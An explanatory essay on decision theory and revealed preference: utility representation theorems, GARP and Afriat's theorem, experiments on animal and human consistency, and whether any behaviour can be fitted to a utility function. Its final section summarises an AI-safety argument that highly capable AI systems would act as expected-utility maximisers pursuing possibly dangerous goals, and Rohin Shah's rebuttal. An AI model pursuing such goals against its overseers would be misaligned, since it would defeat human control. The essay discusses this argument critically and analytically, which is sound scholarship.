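# When does consistent choice show that an agent has a utility function?

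## What are the two things meant by saying that an agent has a utility function?

A utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for better options. Economists use utility functions to describe what shoppers buy, biologists use similar functions to describe how animals forage, and designers of artificial agents use them to specify what a machine should bring about. An agent, in this literature, is anything that selects among possible actions, such as a person, a pigeon, a firm or a program. When people in these fields say that an agent "has" a utility function, they may mean either of two claims, and one can be true while the other is false.

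Suppose an experimenter offers a pigeon two dishes of food at a time, and day after day it takes peas over maize, maize over wheat, and peas over wheat. Its choices fit a ranking with peas at the top and wheat at the bottom. A different claim is that the pigeon consults a ranking when it chooses, meaning that something in its brain registers how good each food is and helps determine which dish it walks to. A record of choices is enough to check the claim about fit, but to check the claim about consulting, somebody has to find out how the pigeon works, or at least make a good inference about it.

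### Preferences, choices and numbers

A preference relation specifies, for each pair of options, whether one is at least as good as the other for the agent. A choice function describes behaviour by pairing every menu with the option the agent takes from it. The pigeon's three foods make four menus with more than one option (three pairs, plus all three foods together). If the pigeon always takes exactly one food, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Only six of them match a strict ranking, one for each order of the three foods. The other eighteen fit no strict ranking. For example, the pigeon might take peas over maize, maize over wheat and wheat over peas, or it might take peas from every pair that includes them but maize when all three foods are available.

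A value ordering is a ranking that is complete (any two options can be compared) and transitive (if peas are at least as good as maize, and maize as wheat, then peas are at least as good as wheat). A utility function gives each option in such an ordering a number, with higher numbers for better options. Peas, maize and wheat could get 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0.5, since only the order of the numbers matters so far. The pigeon whose choices go in a circle has no utility function over the three foods, because peas would need a higher number than maize, maize than wheat, and wheat than peas.

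Decision theorists have extended this idea to gambles with representation theorems. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) explains that such a theorem shows that a preference ordering over uncertain prospects, if it has certain formal properties, is equivalent to a ranking of those prospects by expected value. The equivalence is between two descriptions, so it leaves open whether the agent calculates an expected value, or anything else. The same paper raises the more basic difficulty that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the agent believes. For example, a pigeon that walks to the maize may like maize better, or it may have mistaken the peas for gravel.

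A writer who uses the word "preference" could mean either claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that both the notion and its analysis vary between disciplines. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), the philosopher David Spurrett separates having preferences from merely exhibiting them. In his terms, an agent has preferences when it produces and processes internal states that represent expected values, and exhibits them when its behaviour more or less consistently maximises something.

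### Ultimate currencies

Spurrett drew the distinction by examining a claim made in several sciences, that an agent needs a "common currency", a single scale on which all its options have more or less value. Neuroscientists who say this about rats trading off sugar solution against electrical stimulation of the brain mean a scale of reward to the individual rat. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour serves survival and reproduction, mean a scale that measures the costs and benefits of behaviour in terms of fitness. Spurrett thought the two groups were arguing for different conclusions, and gave the two ideas separate names in a blog post, *Currencies can be 'ultimate' or 'proximal'* (2013). *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims* (Spurrett 2014) discusses them more fully.

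An ultimate currency is part of an observer's theory of the agent. Any single ranking of options counts as one if the agent's behaviour is at least approximately consistent with it. Spurrett gives the example of a man called Jim whose every action efficiently serves the glory of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Ranking options by how well they serve the Monster's glory then gives an ultimate currency for Jim, even if he has never heard of the Monster. A proximal currency, by contrast, plays a part in how the agent chooses what to do.

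Spurrett picks out two families of ultimate currency that are of scientific interest, unlike most imaginable ones. An evolutionary currency ranks options by their contribution to fitness. A subjective currency, the kind economists and behavioural psychologists use, ranks them by whatever the individual's own choices reveal, whether or not that relates to fitness. Behaviour can fit either currency without fitting the other. Laboratory animals will work for sweeteners that contain no nourishment, so those sweeteners have substantial value in a subjective currency but not in an evolutionary one. In many bird species, the number of eggs in a clutch is close to what would maximise the parents' lifetime reproductive success, yet there is little reason to think that rewarding or punishing a bird would change the number. So clutch size fits an evolutionary currency, but an economist would not call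 it a choice.

An evolutionary claim is harder to establish than a subjective one, because it requires choices that consistently promote fitness, not just consistent choices. Behavioural ecologists have had their best results in restricted areas such as foraging, often using a proxy for fitness such as the net rate of energy intake. They have had much less success with how an animal divides its time between food, mates and safety over its whole life. Subjective claims are difficult because people disagree about what counts as consistent. Economists mostly rule out circular preferences, arguing that an agent with them would pay for a series of trades that left it with nothing. Behavioural psychologists accept that animals value a reward roughly in inverse proportion to its delay, which can make a preference reverse as a small reward gets closer. They still call this pattern orderly because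 they can predict it.

Spurrett admits that he uses "ultimate" differently from biologists. In biology, an ultimate explanation of a trait usually appeals to its contribution to fitness, and a proximate explanation describes the mechanism behind it. Spurrett keeps the link between "proximal" and mechanism but lets "ultimate" cover any scale that behaviour fits. Suppose a mountaineer keeps choosing cold, painful climbs over comfortable holidays, and someone ranks her options by her choices. That ranking is an ultimate currency in Spurrett's sense, of the subjective kind, but it isn't an ultimate explanation in the biologist's sense because it doesn't involve reproduction.

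With artificial agents, the designer's utility function is another scale to keep separate. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on the design of AI systems, treats the utility function as external to the agent and uses it to define the problem that the designer has to solve. An agent's design may include an explicit representation of this function, but it doesn't have to. Nor is the function automatically an ultimate currency, because a badly built agent may behave in ways that hardly fit it.

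### What a proximal currency has to be

The conditions on a proximal currency are much stricter. Spurrett requires a structured and integrated set of states that carry information about how actions, or states of the world, map onto values in an ultimate currency. The processes that select the agent's actions must also use that information.

Each part of this definition excludes something. Two gauges, one for hunger and one for thirst, are not integrated if they never influence the same decision. A detector for the smell of food carries information about the world, but that is not by itself information about how good it would be to eat. An earlier draft of the article, which Spurrett posted on his blog, lacked the condition about use and required only a supportable mapping between the internal states and values. Suppose an animal's pulse rose with the quality of each meal on offer. A physiologist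 could infer the animal's valuations from its pulse, so the draft definition would seem to include the pulse. The published definition excludes it if nothing in the animal's choice process responds to the pulse.

The definition doesn't require the states to be conscious or to form a stored list. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post on how brains learn from reward, Spurrett calls it hardly credible that a brain contains something like a great ruler with outcomes marked along it, since the ruler would need an entry for one beer, two beers, three beers and every sip in between. He thinks it more likely that brains generate values when they face a particular set of options. Each value must still be linked to the thing it is the value of.

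Spurrett's two contrasting cases are a sea slug and a chess program. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it encounters, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while it is laying them. An observer who ranked the slug's options by fitness would put eating those eggs near the bottom, and the slug's behaviour would fit that ranking. But the behaviour is produced by a hormone, released during laying, that inhibits movement of the slug's mouth. Laying suppresses feeding without the slug ranking anything, and Spurrett states explicitly that no state of the slug represents its own eggs as a poor meal.

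Timings from a related animal help show how little the eggs themselves have to do with it. Stuart (1978) injected seven starved *Aplysia*, marine slugs that eat algae, with a crude extract containing egg-laying hormone. The animals stopped eating at about 17 minutes, and their first eggs appeared at about 29. Since they stopped before there were any eggs, and the food they gave up was algae, it is hard to explain the change by saying that they valued eggs less.

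A conventional chess program, unlike the slug, uses scores to choose what to do. It generates a tree of possible continuations, alternating its own moves with the opponent's replies, as far ahead as time allows. An algorithm then assigns a value to the positions it has reached. (A very crude one might count nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn, and subtract the opponent's total.) The program compares the moves by the values they lead to and plays the best it has found. It therefore meets all the conditions. The scores form one scale, they carry information about how good each position is, and the part of the program that picks the move uses them. If someone deleted the scores, the program would have no basis for its choice.

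Many mechanisms between these two produce sensible behaviour and still don't qualify. A car's airbag inflates when an accelerometer registers a crash. Spurrett allows that someone might call the accelerometer's signal a representation, but it encodes no value and nothing compares it with an alternative. In a more recent paper, *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett imagines a robot that uses lookup tables to settle which of several incompatible movements it will make. Its behaviour could be perfectly orderly without qualifying. Yet in the same paper he counts a learned policy as involving preferences, even when it takes the form of a lookup table, because it ranks actions as better or worse in each situation. The natural way to reconcile these claims is to look at what the table holds. A table that lists only the winning action for each situation contains no values,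 while one that lists a number for every action, with a rule to take the highest, does. An observer who saw only the robot's movements might be unable to tell which kind of table it had.

The sea slug example covers only one mechanism in the animal. Earlier research described a hierarchy of behaviours that switch one another off. According to *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance*, feeding suppresses withdrawal from a touch, and escape swimming dominates feeding. This behaviour fits a ranking (escape, then feeding, then withdrawal) even if nothing in the animal represents a value. But later work found something closer to a calculation of costs and benefits. In *Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation*, Brown, Caetano-Anollés and colleagues (2018) built a virtual *Pleurobranchaea* based on what physiologists had learned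 about the real animal's circuits. The simulation combines the smell of food, learned associations with particular prey, and how full the animal is into one quantity, the "appetitive state". The virtual slug turns towards a stimulus when this quantity is above a threshold and away when it is below. A very hungry one will go for prey it has learned is noxious, and a very full one avoids prey it would otherwise eat, as real slugs do.

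That quantity carries information about value, and the circuit that controls turning uses it. It looks a lot like a proximal currency, though a local one that covers little besides approach and avoidance. So the slug may use a scale of value to decide whether to approach a meal, but leave its eggs alone without using one. Spurrett expects this sort of unevenness. He suggests that a creature might have finely graded preferences over what it eats, yet switch between foraging and its other activities in a way that involves no preferences.

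Writers can switch from one kind of claim to the other without noticing. *A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision* first describes appetitive state as the sum of sensation, internal state and learning, which is a claim about process. The next sentence defines it operationally as the likelihood that the animal will perform certain behaviours, which is a claim about pattern. This may be harmless in the slug's case, since physiologists have traced the circuit and can check that the process and the pattern occur together. For an agent whose internal workings nobody has examined, we would have only the measured likelihood.

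### Pattern, process and the step between them

Spurrett sorts the scientific questions about common currencies into three groups. Questions about pattern concern whether an agent's behaviour is consistent with a single value ordering, what kind and degree of order it shows, and which theory makes sense of that order. Questions about process concern whether the process producing the behaviour uses a representation of value. The rest concern how the answers bear on each other, particularly whether order in an agent's behaviour is evidence of a value scale inside it.

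Spurrett points out that people who assert a proximal currency usually also assert an ultimate one, because they expect order in the decision process to show up in the choices. The reverse does not generally hold. Many microeconomists, for example, deliberately leave psychology out of their work. Some biologists go further and credit plants with adaptive behaviour, which gives a plant an ultimate currency although it has no cognitive states.

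The main disagreement is about whether the inner scale can be inferred from the outer order, and part of it is about what should count as a representation. Dennett (2019), who calls Spurrett's analysis "useful and surefooted", holds that an agent definitely needs a functional bottleneck where candidate actions compete, though probably not at a single place in the brain. He would rather not argue about whether the bottleneck represents anything. Spurrett wrote in passing, in a May 2013 blog post on sacred values, that no general argument establishes a common currency. He thinks humans approximately have one some of the time, but that this is a contingent fact.

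## When can choices be described as maximising a single scale?

Spurrett remarks that people only approximately have a common currency. For several kinds of option, economists and mathematicians have proved theorems that give conditions under which an agent has one exactly, in the form of a utility function. The conditions get more demanding as the options get richer.

### A finite list of options

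When there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function to exist. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove this by constructing one. They assign 1 to the worst option, or to all the options tied for worst, then assign 2 in the same way among the remaining options, and so on until every option has a number.

Their example is a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A filmgoer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The seat at the front right gets 1, its neighbour gets 2, and so on up to the seat at the back left, which gets 2,000. As with the pigeon's foods, only the order of the numbers matters. Any increasing transformation, such as doubling or cubing every number, works equally well, so we can't conclude that she likes seat 2,000 twice as much as seat 1,000.

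Economists use the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) to get from choices to an ordering. A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what an agent chose when other options were available. For an agent that takes exactly one option from every menu, WARP requires that if it ever takes peas when maize is available, it never takes maize when peas are available. Osborne and Rubinstein use an equivalent condition, that removing options the agent didn't choose never changes its choice. They prove that any agent meeting this condition on a finite set of options behaves as if it followed a ranking. Whatever the agent takes from the full menu ranks first, whatever it takes once that option is removed ranks second, and so on.

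The ranking that fits an agent's choices may not match her opinion of the options. Suppose an employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. Her choices satisfy WARP. The ranking that fits them lists the acceptable candidates in alphabetical order, followed by the unacceptable ones in reverse alphabetical order. It puts an adequate Adams above a brilliant Young, even though the employer thinks Young is better. By contrast, a voter who always picks the most central candidate violates WARP. From five candidates lined up from left to right she picks the third, but if the first two withdraw she picks the fourth, even though the third is still running.

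Real people often fail these tests. Osborne and Rubinstein asked readers to compare nine holiday packages two at a time, in 36 questions. Only 15% of about 1,300 sets of answers were fully transitive, and the median respondent was inconsistent about 6 of the 84 trios of packages. A quarter of participants were inconsistent about a trio in which two packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. Many of the consistent sets of answers fitted a simple rule, such as comparing only the prices.

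In another of their experiments, a decoy led people to violate WARP. Of about 1,300 people choosing between two cameras, 48% took camera A, which had better reviews, and 52% took camera B, which had more megapixels. When the experimenters then added camera C, which was worse than B in both respects, only 2% chose it, but B's share rose to 68% and A's fell to 30%. Some people evidently preferred A to B until C became available, even though they didn't want C.

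### Continuous quantities

The filmgoer's preferences are lexicographic, meaning that one feature has absolute priority and another only breaks ties, as with the letters of words in a dictionary. A utility function can still represent them, because a cinema shows only finitely many films. But suppose someone has lexicographic preferences over bread and wine, each available in any quantity from 0 to 1. She always prefers the bundle with more bread, however small the difference, and considers the wine only if the bread is equal. Her ordering is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it. Osborne and Rubinstein credit this result to Debreu (1954).

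Suppose, for contradiction, that a utility function existed. For any given amount of bread, it would have to assign a higher number to the bundle with a full measure of wine than to the bundle with none, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different amounts of bread cannot overlap, because the agent prefers more bread regardless of the wine, so the gap for a larger amount lies entirely above the gap for a smaller one. Every gap on the number line contains a fraction, so each amount of bread could be matched with a different fraction. But Cantor proved that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1, and so more possible amounts of bread, than there are fractions. This matching is therefore impossible, and no such utility function exists.

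A utility function can exist even when there are infinitely many options. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, shows that the step-by-step construction still works when the options form an endless list. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) sets out another theorem of Debreu's, that a complete and transitive ordering has a utility function if and only if it is "Debreu separable". This means that some options can be listed as markers so that, whenever one option is better than another, a marker lies between them or coincides with one of them. With bread and wine, every amount of bread would need its own marker, and even an endless list can't include them all.

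Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that preferences are continuous, so that a ranking that holds all along a sequence of bundles doesn't reverse at its limit. Lexicographic preferences can reverse in this way. Someone who ranks bundles by bread, and uses wine only to break ties, prefers half a loaf and a crumb without wine to half a loaf with wine, however small the crumb. Once the crumb is gone, they prefer the bundle with wine. Debreu proved that a continuous utility function exists for continuous preferences over ordinary quantities of goods. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) gives the exact topological conditions.

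### Gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added two axioms to completeness and transitivity to cover lotteries, options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. Continuity here requires that if peas are better than maize and maize is better than wheat, then some gamble between peas and wheat is exactly as good as maize. Independence requires that swapping one possible prize in a lottery for something better makes the whole lottery better, whatever the other prizes are. An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the numbers assigned to the prizes, weighted by the prizes' probabilities.

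Osborne and Rubinstein's proof also shows how to measure the numbers. Peas, the best prize, get 1, and wheat, the worst, gets 0. Suppose the pigeon is indifferent between maize and a gamble with a 60% chance of peas and a 40% chance of wheat. Then maize gets 0.6. We can replace each prize in any lottery with its equivalent gamble between peas and wheat. By independence, the pigeon is indifferent between the original lottery and the new one. For example, an even chance of maize or wheat becomes a 30% chance of peas and a 70% chance of wheat. Every lottery reduces this way to a probability of getting peas, and the pigeon prefers the lottery with the highest probability.

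These numbers can be changed in far fewer ways than ordinal ones. Multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each preserves every comparison between lotteries, but any other change to the prizes' values would alter some comparison. The values 3, 2 and 1 for peas, maize and wheat were interchangeable with 100, 7 and 0.5 when only their order mattered, but they now imply different choices between lotteries. A pigeon with values of 3, 2 and 1 finds maize exactly as good as an even chance of peas or wheat, while one with values of 100, 7 and 0.5 would give up maize for a 7% chance of peas and a 93% chance of wheat.

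People violate the independence axiom in a well-known way. Osborne and Rubinstein asked 7,932 students to choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and also between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. The first question offers the same prizes as the second at a quarter of the probability, so independence requires the same preference in both. About 51% of the students complied. Another 44% chose the $4,000 gamble in the first question and the certain $3,000 in the second. Osborne and Rubinstein count themselves in this group and see nothing wrong with these choices. The choices can still come from a complete and transitive ordering of lotteries, but not from an ordering by expected utility.

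### A handful of purchases

An observer rarely sees an agent choose from every possible menu. Economists more often have a short list of purchases and the prices at the time. If a shopper bought one bundle of goods when another cost no more, economists infer that the bundle bought is at least as good. If the other bundle was strictly cheaper, they infer that the one bought is better, because the shopper could have had the cheaper bundle and something extra. This assumes that more is better. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that without an assumption of this kind, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits any set of purchases.

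The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out circles in these inferences. No chain of purchases may run from one bundle through others and back to the start, with each at least as good as the next, if any link is strict. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, is that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if it fits some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function. ("Concave" means, roughly, that extra units of a good never add more than earlier ones did.)

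For example, suppose an agent spends its whole budget of 8 on 3 oranges and 2 apples when oranges cost 2 and apples cost 1. Then the prices swap, and it spends 8 on 2 oranges and 3 apples. At the first prices, the second bundle would have cost only 7, so the agent could have bought it and another apple. At the second prices, the first bundle would also have cost 7. These purchases fail the test because an increasing utility function would have to rank each bundle strictly above the other, which is impossible. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) use the same budget and prices in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, where they apply GARP to worms.

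Suppose instead that the agent buys 2 oranges and 4 apples at the first prices, and 4 oranges and 2 apples at the second. Each bundle costs 8 at the prices where the agent bought it and 10 at the other prices. The purchases don't conflict, because the agent could never afford the bundle it didn't buy. One utility function that fits them is the number of oranges multiplied by the number of apples. Both bundles have a utility of 8, and every other bundle within either budget has a lower utility.

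Afriat's method finds another. It looks for a utility u and a positive rate λ for each purchase, such that for any two purchases s and t,

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) credits Hal Varian with interpreting λ as the marginal utility of income, the extra utility from another unit of money. For the inconsistent pair, the formula requires each utility to be lower than the other, which is impossible. For the consistent pair, setting both utilities to 8 and both rates to 1 satisfies the formula. A bundle's utility is then the smaller of two totals: twice the number of oranges plus the number of apples, or the number of oranges plus twice the number of apples.

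Both functions fit the two purchases perfectly, but they rank other bundles differently. Multiplying gives 1 orange and 7 apples a value of 7, which makes this bundle worse than 2 oranges and 4 apples. Afriat's function gives it 9, which makes it better. A few purchases therefore leave open the order of the bundles as well as the numbers assigned to them.

Katzen and colleagues note that with two goods, any set of purchases that breaks GARP includes two that contradict each other directly. With three goods, the conflict may appear only in a longer chain of purchases. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 and makes three purchases of oranges, apples and pears.

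| Prices (orange, apple, pear) | Bundle bought | Cost of A (2, 1, 2) | Cost of B (2, 2, 1) | Cost of C (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 3, 1, 2 | B | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 2, 3, 1 | C | 9 | 11 | 10 |

The agent bought A when B was cheaper, B when C was cheaper, and C when A was cheaper. No two of these purchases contradict each other, so they pass WARP, but together they form a cycle, so they fail GARP.

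The theorem also implies that any finite set of purchases that fits preferences in which a little more of something is always better also fits a continuous, concave utility function. The bread and wine lover's lexicographic preferences are of this kind, so although they have no utility function, no finite record of her shopping could show this. If she spends everything on bread, an observer can say that she values bread a thousand times as much as wine, and this will fit as long as bread never costs a thousand times as much. Even an infinite record of purchases fits some utility function if it satisfies GARP. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) credits this result to Philip Reny, who found that such a function has many, though not all, of the convenient properties guaranteed in the finite case.

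### Nearly consistent choices

A set of choices either satisfies GARP or violates it, and Dziewulski and colleagues report that violations are very common in empirical studies. Economists therefore want to measure how severe a violation is, and they most commonly use Afriat's efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. Under this measure, one bundle counts as revealed better than another only if the other would have cost less than some fraction of what the agent spent. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) describes it as how far one has to relax the budget to remove every violation.

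In the inconsistent example with oranges and apples, the agent spent 8 each time while the other bundle cost 7. Each bundle counts as strictly better than the other at any fraction above 7/8, but neither does at exactly 7/8, so the index is 7/8, or 0.875. One can think of the agent as wasting up to an eighth of its money. The circle of three purchases scores 0.9, since each time the agent spent 10 and passed over a bundle that cost 9. A high score is weak evidence of consistency, however, if almost any purchases from the same budgets would have scored as high.

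Choices may narrowly fail to fit a single scale because the agent can't tell similar options apart. Suppose it notices a difference between two options only when their values differ by more than 1, and three options are worth 0, 0.7 and 1.4. It will be indifferent between the first two and between the last two, but will prefer the last to the first. Its indifference isn't transitive, even though its choices are based on a single scale. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, the efficiency index can be interpreted in terms of such just-noticeable differences.

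Another approach is to build randomness into the theory. Spurrett mentions two ways to do this. On the "trembling hands" view, the agent has one fixed ordering but sometimes slips when acting on it. In a random utility model, the utilities themselves vary. On each occasion, the agent draws an ordering from a probability distribution and chooses the option that ranks highest. The same mathematics can describe a population of people with different fixed orderings.

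These two kinds of noise can produce different patterns of choice. Suppose that each day a pigeon is equally likely to have any of three rankings, from best to worst: peas, maize, wheat; maize, wheat, peas; or wheat, peas, maize. Over many days it will take peas over maize, maize over wheat, and wheat over peas, each two thirds of the time. Its majority choices form a cycle, although its choices on any single day are consistent. Trembling hands couldn't produce this cycle if the pigeon had one true ranking and slipped less than half the time on each pair, because its majority choices would then follow that ranking.

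Random utility still rules out some behaviour. Any ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in a circle, so the three proportions can't add up to more than 2. A pigeon that made each of those choices 70% of the time would fit no mixture of rankings, because its proportions would add up to 2.1. Adding an option to a menu also can't make an existing option more popular, because people who choose by a ranking could switch only to the new option. In the camera experiment, adding C raised B's share by 16 percentage points, which is evidence against random utility as well as WARP. Dziewulski and colleagues cite work by McFadden and Richter (1991) and others on testing random utility models with budgets.

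A random utility model, however, describes an agent with a set of possible rankings of its options and a probability for each, so an agent that fits the model may not keep the same ranking from one day to the next.

### Preferences that change with time

Behavioural psychologists accept that some inconsistency is orderly. These preference reversals come from valuing rewards in inverse proportion to their delay, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. Spurrett traces it to the matching law, under which animals divide their behaviour between options in proportion to the rewards.

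A common version of the formula divides the size of the reward by one plus the delay in days. An agent that follows it might have a choice between 60 on Friday and 100 on Sunday. On Monday, the smaller reward is worth 60/5 = 12 and the larger one 100/7, or about 14, so the agent prefers to wait for Sunday. On Wednesday both are worth 20. By Friday only the delays have changed, but the smaller reward is now worth 60 and the larger one 100/3, or about 33, so the agent takes the 60.

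Economists have generally preferred exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces value by the same percentage. At 10% a day, the larger reward is worth 35% more than the smaller one on Monday and still 35% more on Friday, so the preference never reverses. Spurrett explains that economists favour this formula largely because they rule out circular preferences, which a hyperbolic discounter will end up with when faced with the right series of choices.

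At each moment, the hyperbolic discounter has a complete and transitive ranking of the available options, and a single formula predicts how that ranking will change. But if "60 on Friday" counts as the same option all week, the agent violates WARP by rejecting it on Monday and choosing it on Friday from the same menu. The agent's choices fit a single scale only if the observer treats a reward four days away and a reward today as different options. A psychologist who wants to predict behaviour has no reason to object to that, but an economist who wants to know whether the agent can carry out a plan does, because the agent planned on Monday to wait and then took the 60 on Friday.

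### Values with no common measure

All these accounts assume that the agent can compare any two options at a given moment, but some agents cannot. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a parent who ranks one option above another only if all her children do. Her preferences are transitive, but she has no ranking between options when her children disagree about them.

Having no ranking between two options is different from being indifferent between them. If someone is indifferent between two jobs, a small pay rise in one should settle the matter, but it may not if she can't compare them. Spurrett notes that the philosophers Bernard Williams and Joseph Raz have suggested that some options have no relative ranking, perhaps because the values at stake are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale.

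In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), Walasek and Brown argue that people normally have no single scale for comparing options, even when choosing between cameras or apartments. They hold that people compare options only on a particular "covering value", such as teaching ability, and that no universal value covers all the others. Their example is a university choosing between two candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite their work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The selectors can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But Walasek and Brown deny that there is a further scale of academic quality for weighing 22 points of h-index against 3 points of teaching.

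Choices alone might not show that the selectors have no ranking of two candidates, since they have to appoint somebody, but the missing comparison could make their choices cyclic. Suppose a third candidate teaches as well as the first but has an h-index of 60. The selectors might choose the teacher over the first researcher on one occasion and this slightly weaker researcher over the teacher on another, without thinking either choice better than its alternative. Yet they would certainly prefer the first researcher to the weaker one. An observer who assumed completeness would conclude that the selectors' preferences form a cycle.

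Walasek and Brown have a more general argument for expecting inconsistency. If an agent can't trade differences on one value against differences on another, the size of those differences doesn't help it choose, and it can use at most how the options rank on each value. It then has to combine several rankings into one, a problem Kenneth Arrow studied for voters. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a complete and transitive result while meeting a few modest conditions, including that no single voter dictates the outcome and that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on a third. Walasek and Brown apply the theorem to one person, with values in place of voters.

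They illustrate it with three apartments. The first is better than the second on location and size, the second is better than the third on location and rent, and the third is better than the first on rent and size. Someone who goes by the majority of features will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In another of their examples, with seven features, the first apartment is best on three and each of the others on two, so the first looks best overall. If somebody else then rents the second, the third beats the first by four features to three.

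The evidence for their view is indirect, and they acknowledge that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. They point out that people are bad at pricing things like health and safety consistently, and that what people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have available. This would be surprising if everyone had a scale that included both money and pain, but less so if different values guide people's choices in different settings. However, an agent with a single scale could also give inconsistent prices if its choices were noisy or its attention were easily steered.

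Arrow's theorem is also weaker support than it first appears. It shows that some combinations of rankings lead to inconsistency, not that a given person will ever meet one. Walasek and Brown themselves note that the problem goes away if the preferences have certain shapes, or if people can use more than ranks. People can also avoid it easily by giving one value strict priority. A university that always hires the better researcher, and considers teaching only to break ties, never trades research off against teaching, but its choices are complete and transitive. For any finite pool of candidates, a utility function can therefore represent those choices, as it can the filmgoer's choices of seat.

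So incommensurable values are compatible with a single value ordering. Walasek and Brown use this point in their reply to the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who argues that some choices between very different goods are easy. Baron's example is a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, who would accept treatment without hesitation even if it slightly raised the risk of miscarriage. Walasek and Brown answer that a person can choose systematically by a rule that involves no trade-offs. They also think that conflicts between values may be fairly rare in daily life, because it is usually clear which value matters at the time. If so, people's choices could be orderly within each setting and still fit no single ranking across all settings.

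## Can any behaviour at all be made to fit a utility function?

If someone's choices fit a different ranking in each setting, an observer can still fit them all to a single ranking by counting the same option in two settings as two options. Psychologists do this to a limited extent when they treat a reward of 60 today and a reward of 60 in four days as different options. But if the observer can divide options as finely as she likes, she can fit a utility function to any behaviour, so she learns nothing about the agent from the fit.

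### Dividing the options

Suppose a woman with an apple pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. She is three pennies poorer and has the fruit she started with. If she prefers more money to less, no utility function over fruit and money fits her swaps. But if we treat "an apple at the start" and "an apple after a cherry" as different options, a utility function can assign them different values, and each swap can count as an improvement. Redescribing the options this way is sometimes reasonable. A traveller who pays to fly from London to Rome, from Rome to Athens and from Athens to London also ends up where she started, but we wouldn't call her inconsistent, because she wanted the trip.

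*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses a harder case from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences form a circle. He explains that staying at home makes him look like a coward if he has turned down mountaineering, but not if he has turned down Rome. Once we split "home" into two options, his choices fit a ranking: home instead of Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home instead of mountaineering.

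If home can be a different option depending on what else is available, so can anything else. If we count each food in each of the pigeon's three pairs as a separate option, there are six options, and each appears in only one choice. The pigeon's choices then can't conflict, whatever it picks. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. Counting options this way also makes the ranking useless for prediction, because we can't infer from a preference for peas over maize whether the pigeon will choose peas over wheat.

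An editors' note in Allen (2006) reports the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik's concern that transitivity rules out very little animal behaviour if an animal's preferences are allowed to depend on its state or the context. Animals' preferences often do depend on these things, and for good reasons. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* describes research suggesting that some apparently irrational animals may be following the best available strategy, because the options on offer carry information. For example, a bird that finds a single mediocre berry might hold out for something better, but eat the berry if there is a rotten one beside it, since the rotten one suggests that nothing better is coming.

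### A utility function for whatever happened

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah applied redescription to whole histories of behaviour. Suppose a pigeon pecks one of two keys three times, which allows eight possible histories, and it pecks left, left, right. A utility function that gives 1 to this history and 0 to the other seven fits the pigeon's behaviour. If it had pecked a different sequence, a function that gave 1 to that sequence and 0 to the rest would have fitted just as well. The research group AI Impacts concludes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI* that any history of behaviour is consistent with an agent being coherent. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that the argument applies even to things that aren't agents, since every object in the universe maximises a function that gives 1 to the actual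 consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

Shah's construction covers a whole policy, meaning what the agent would do after every possible history. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets 1 at every step, which is the most any policy could get, so its policy maximises total utility. The construction works for any such policy, whether the agent is a chess champion or a robot that only twitches.

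Shah was responding, roughly, to the argument that a very intelligent AI system wouldn't make choices that left it certain to lose out, so it would look like a maximiser of expected utility, and so it would pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. Shah rejects the last step, because the twitching robot also maximises a utility function and has no goals in any ordinary sense. Shah does expect people to build AI systems that pursue goals, but bases this on what people want from AI, not on the theorems.

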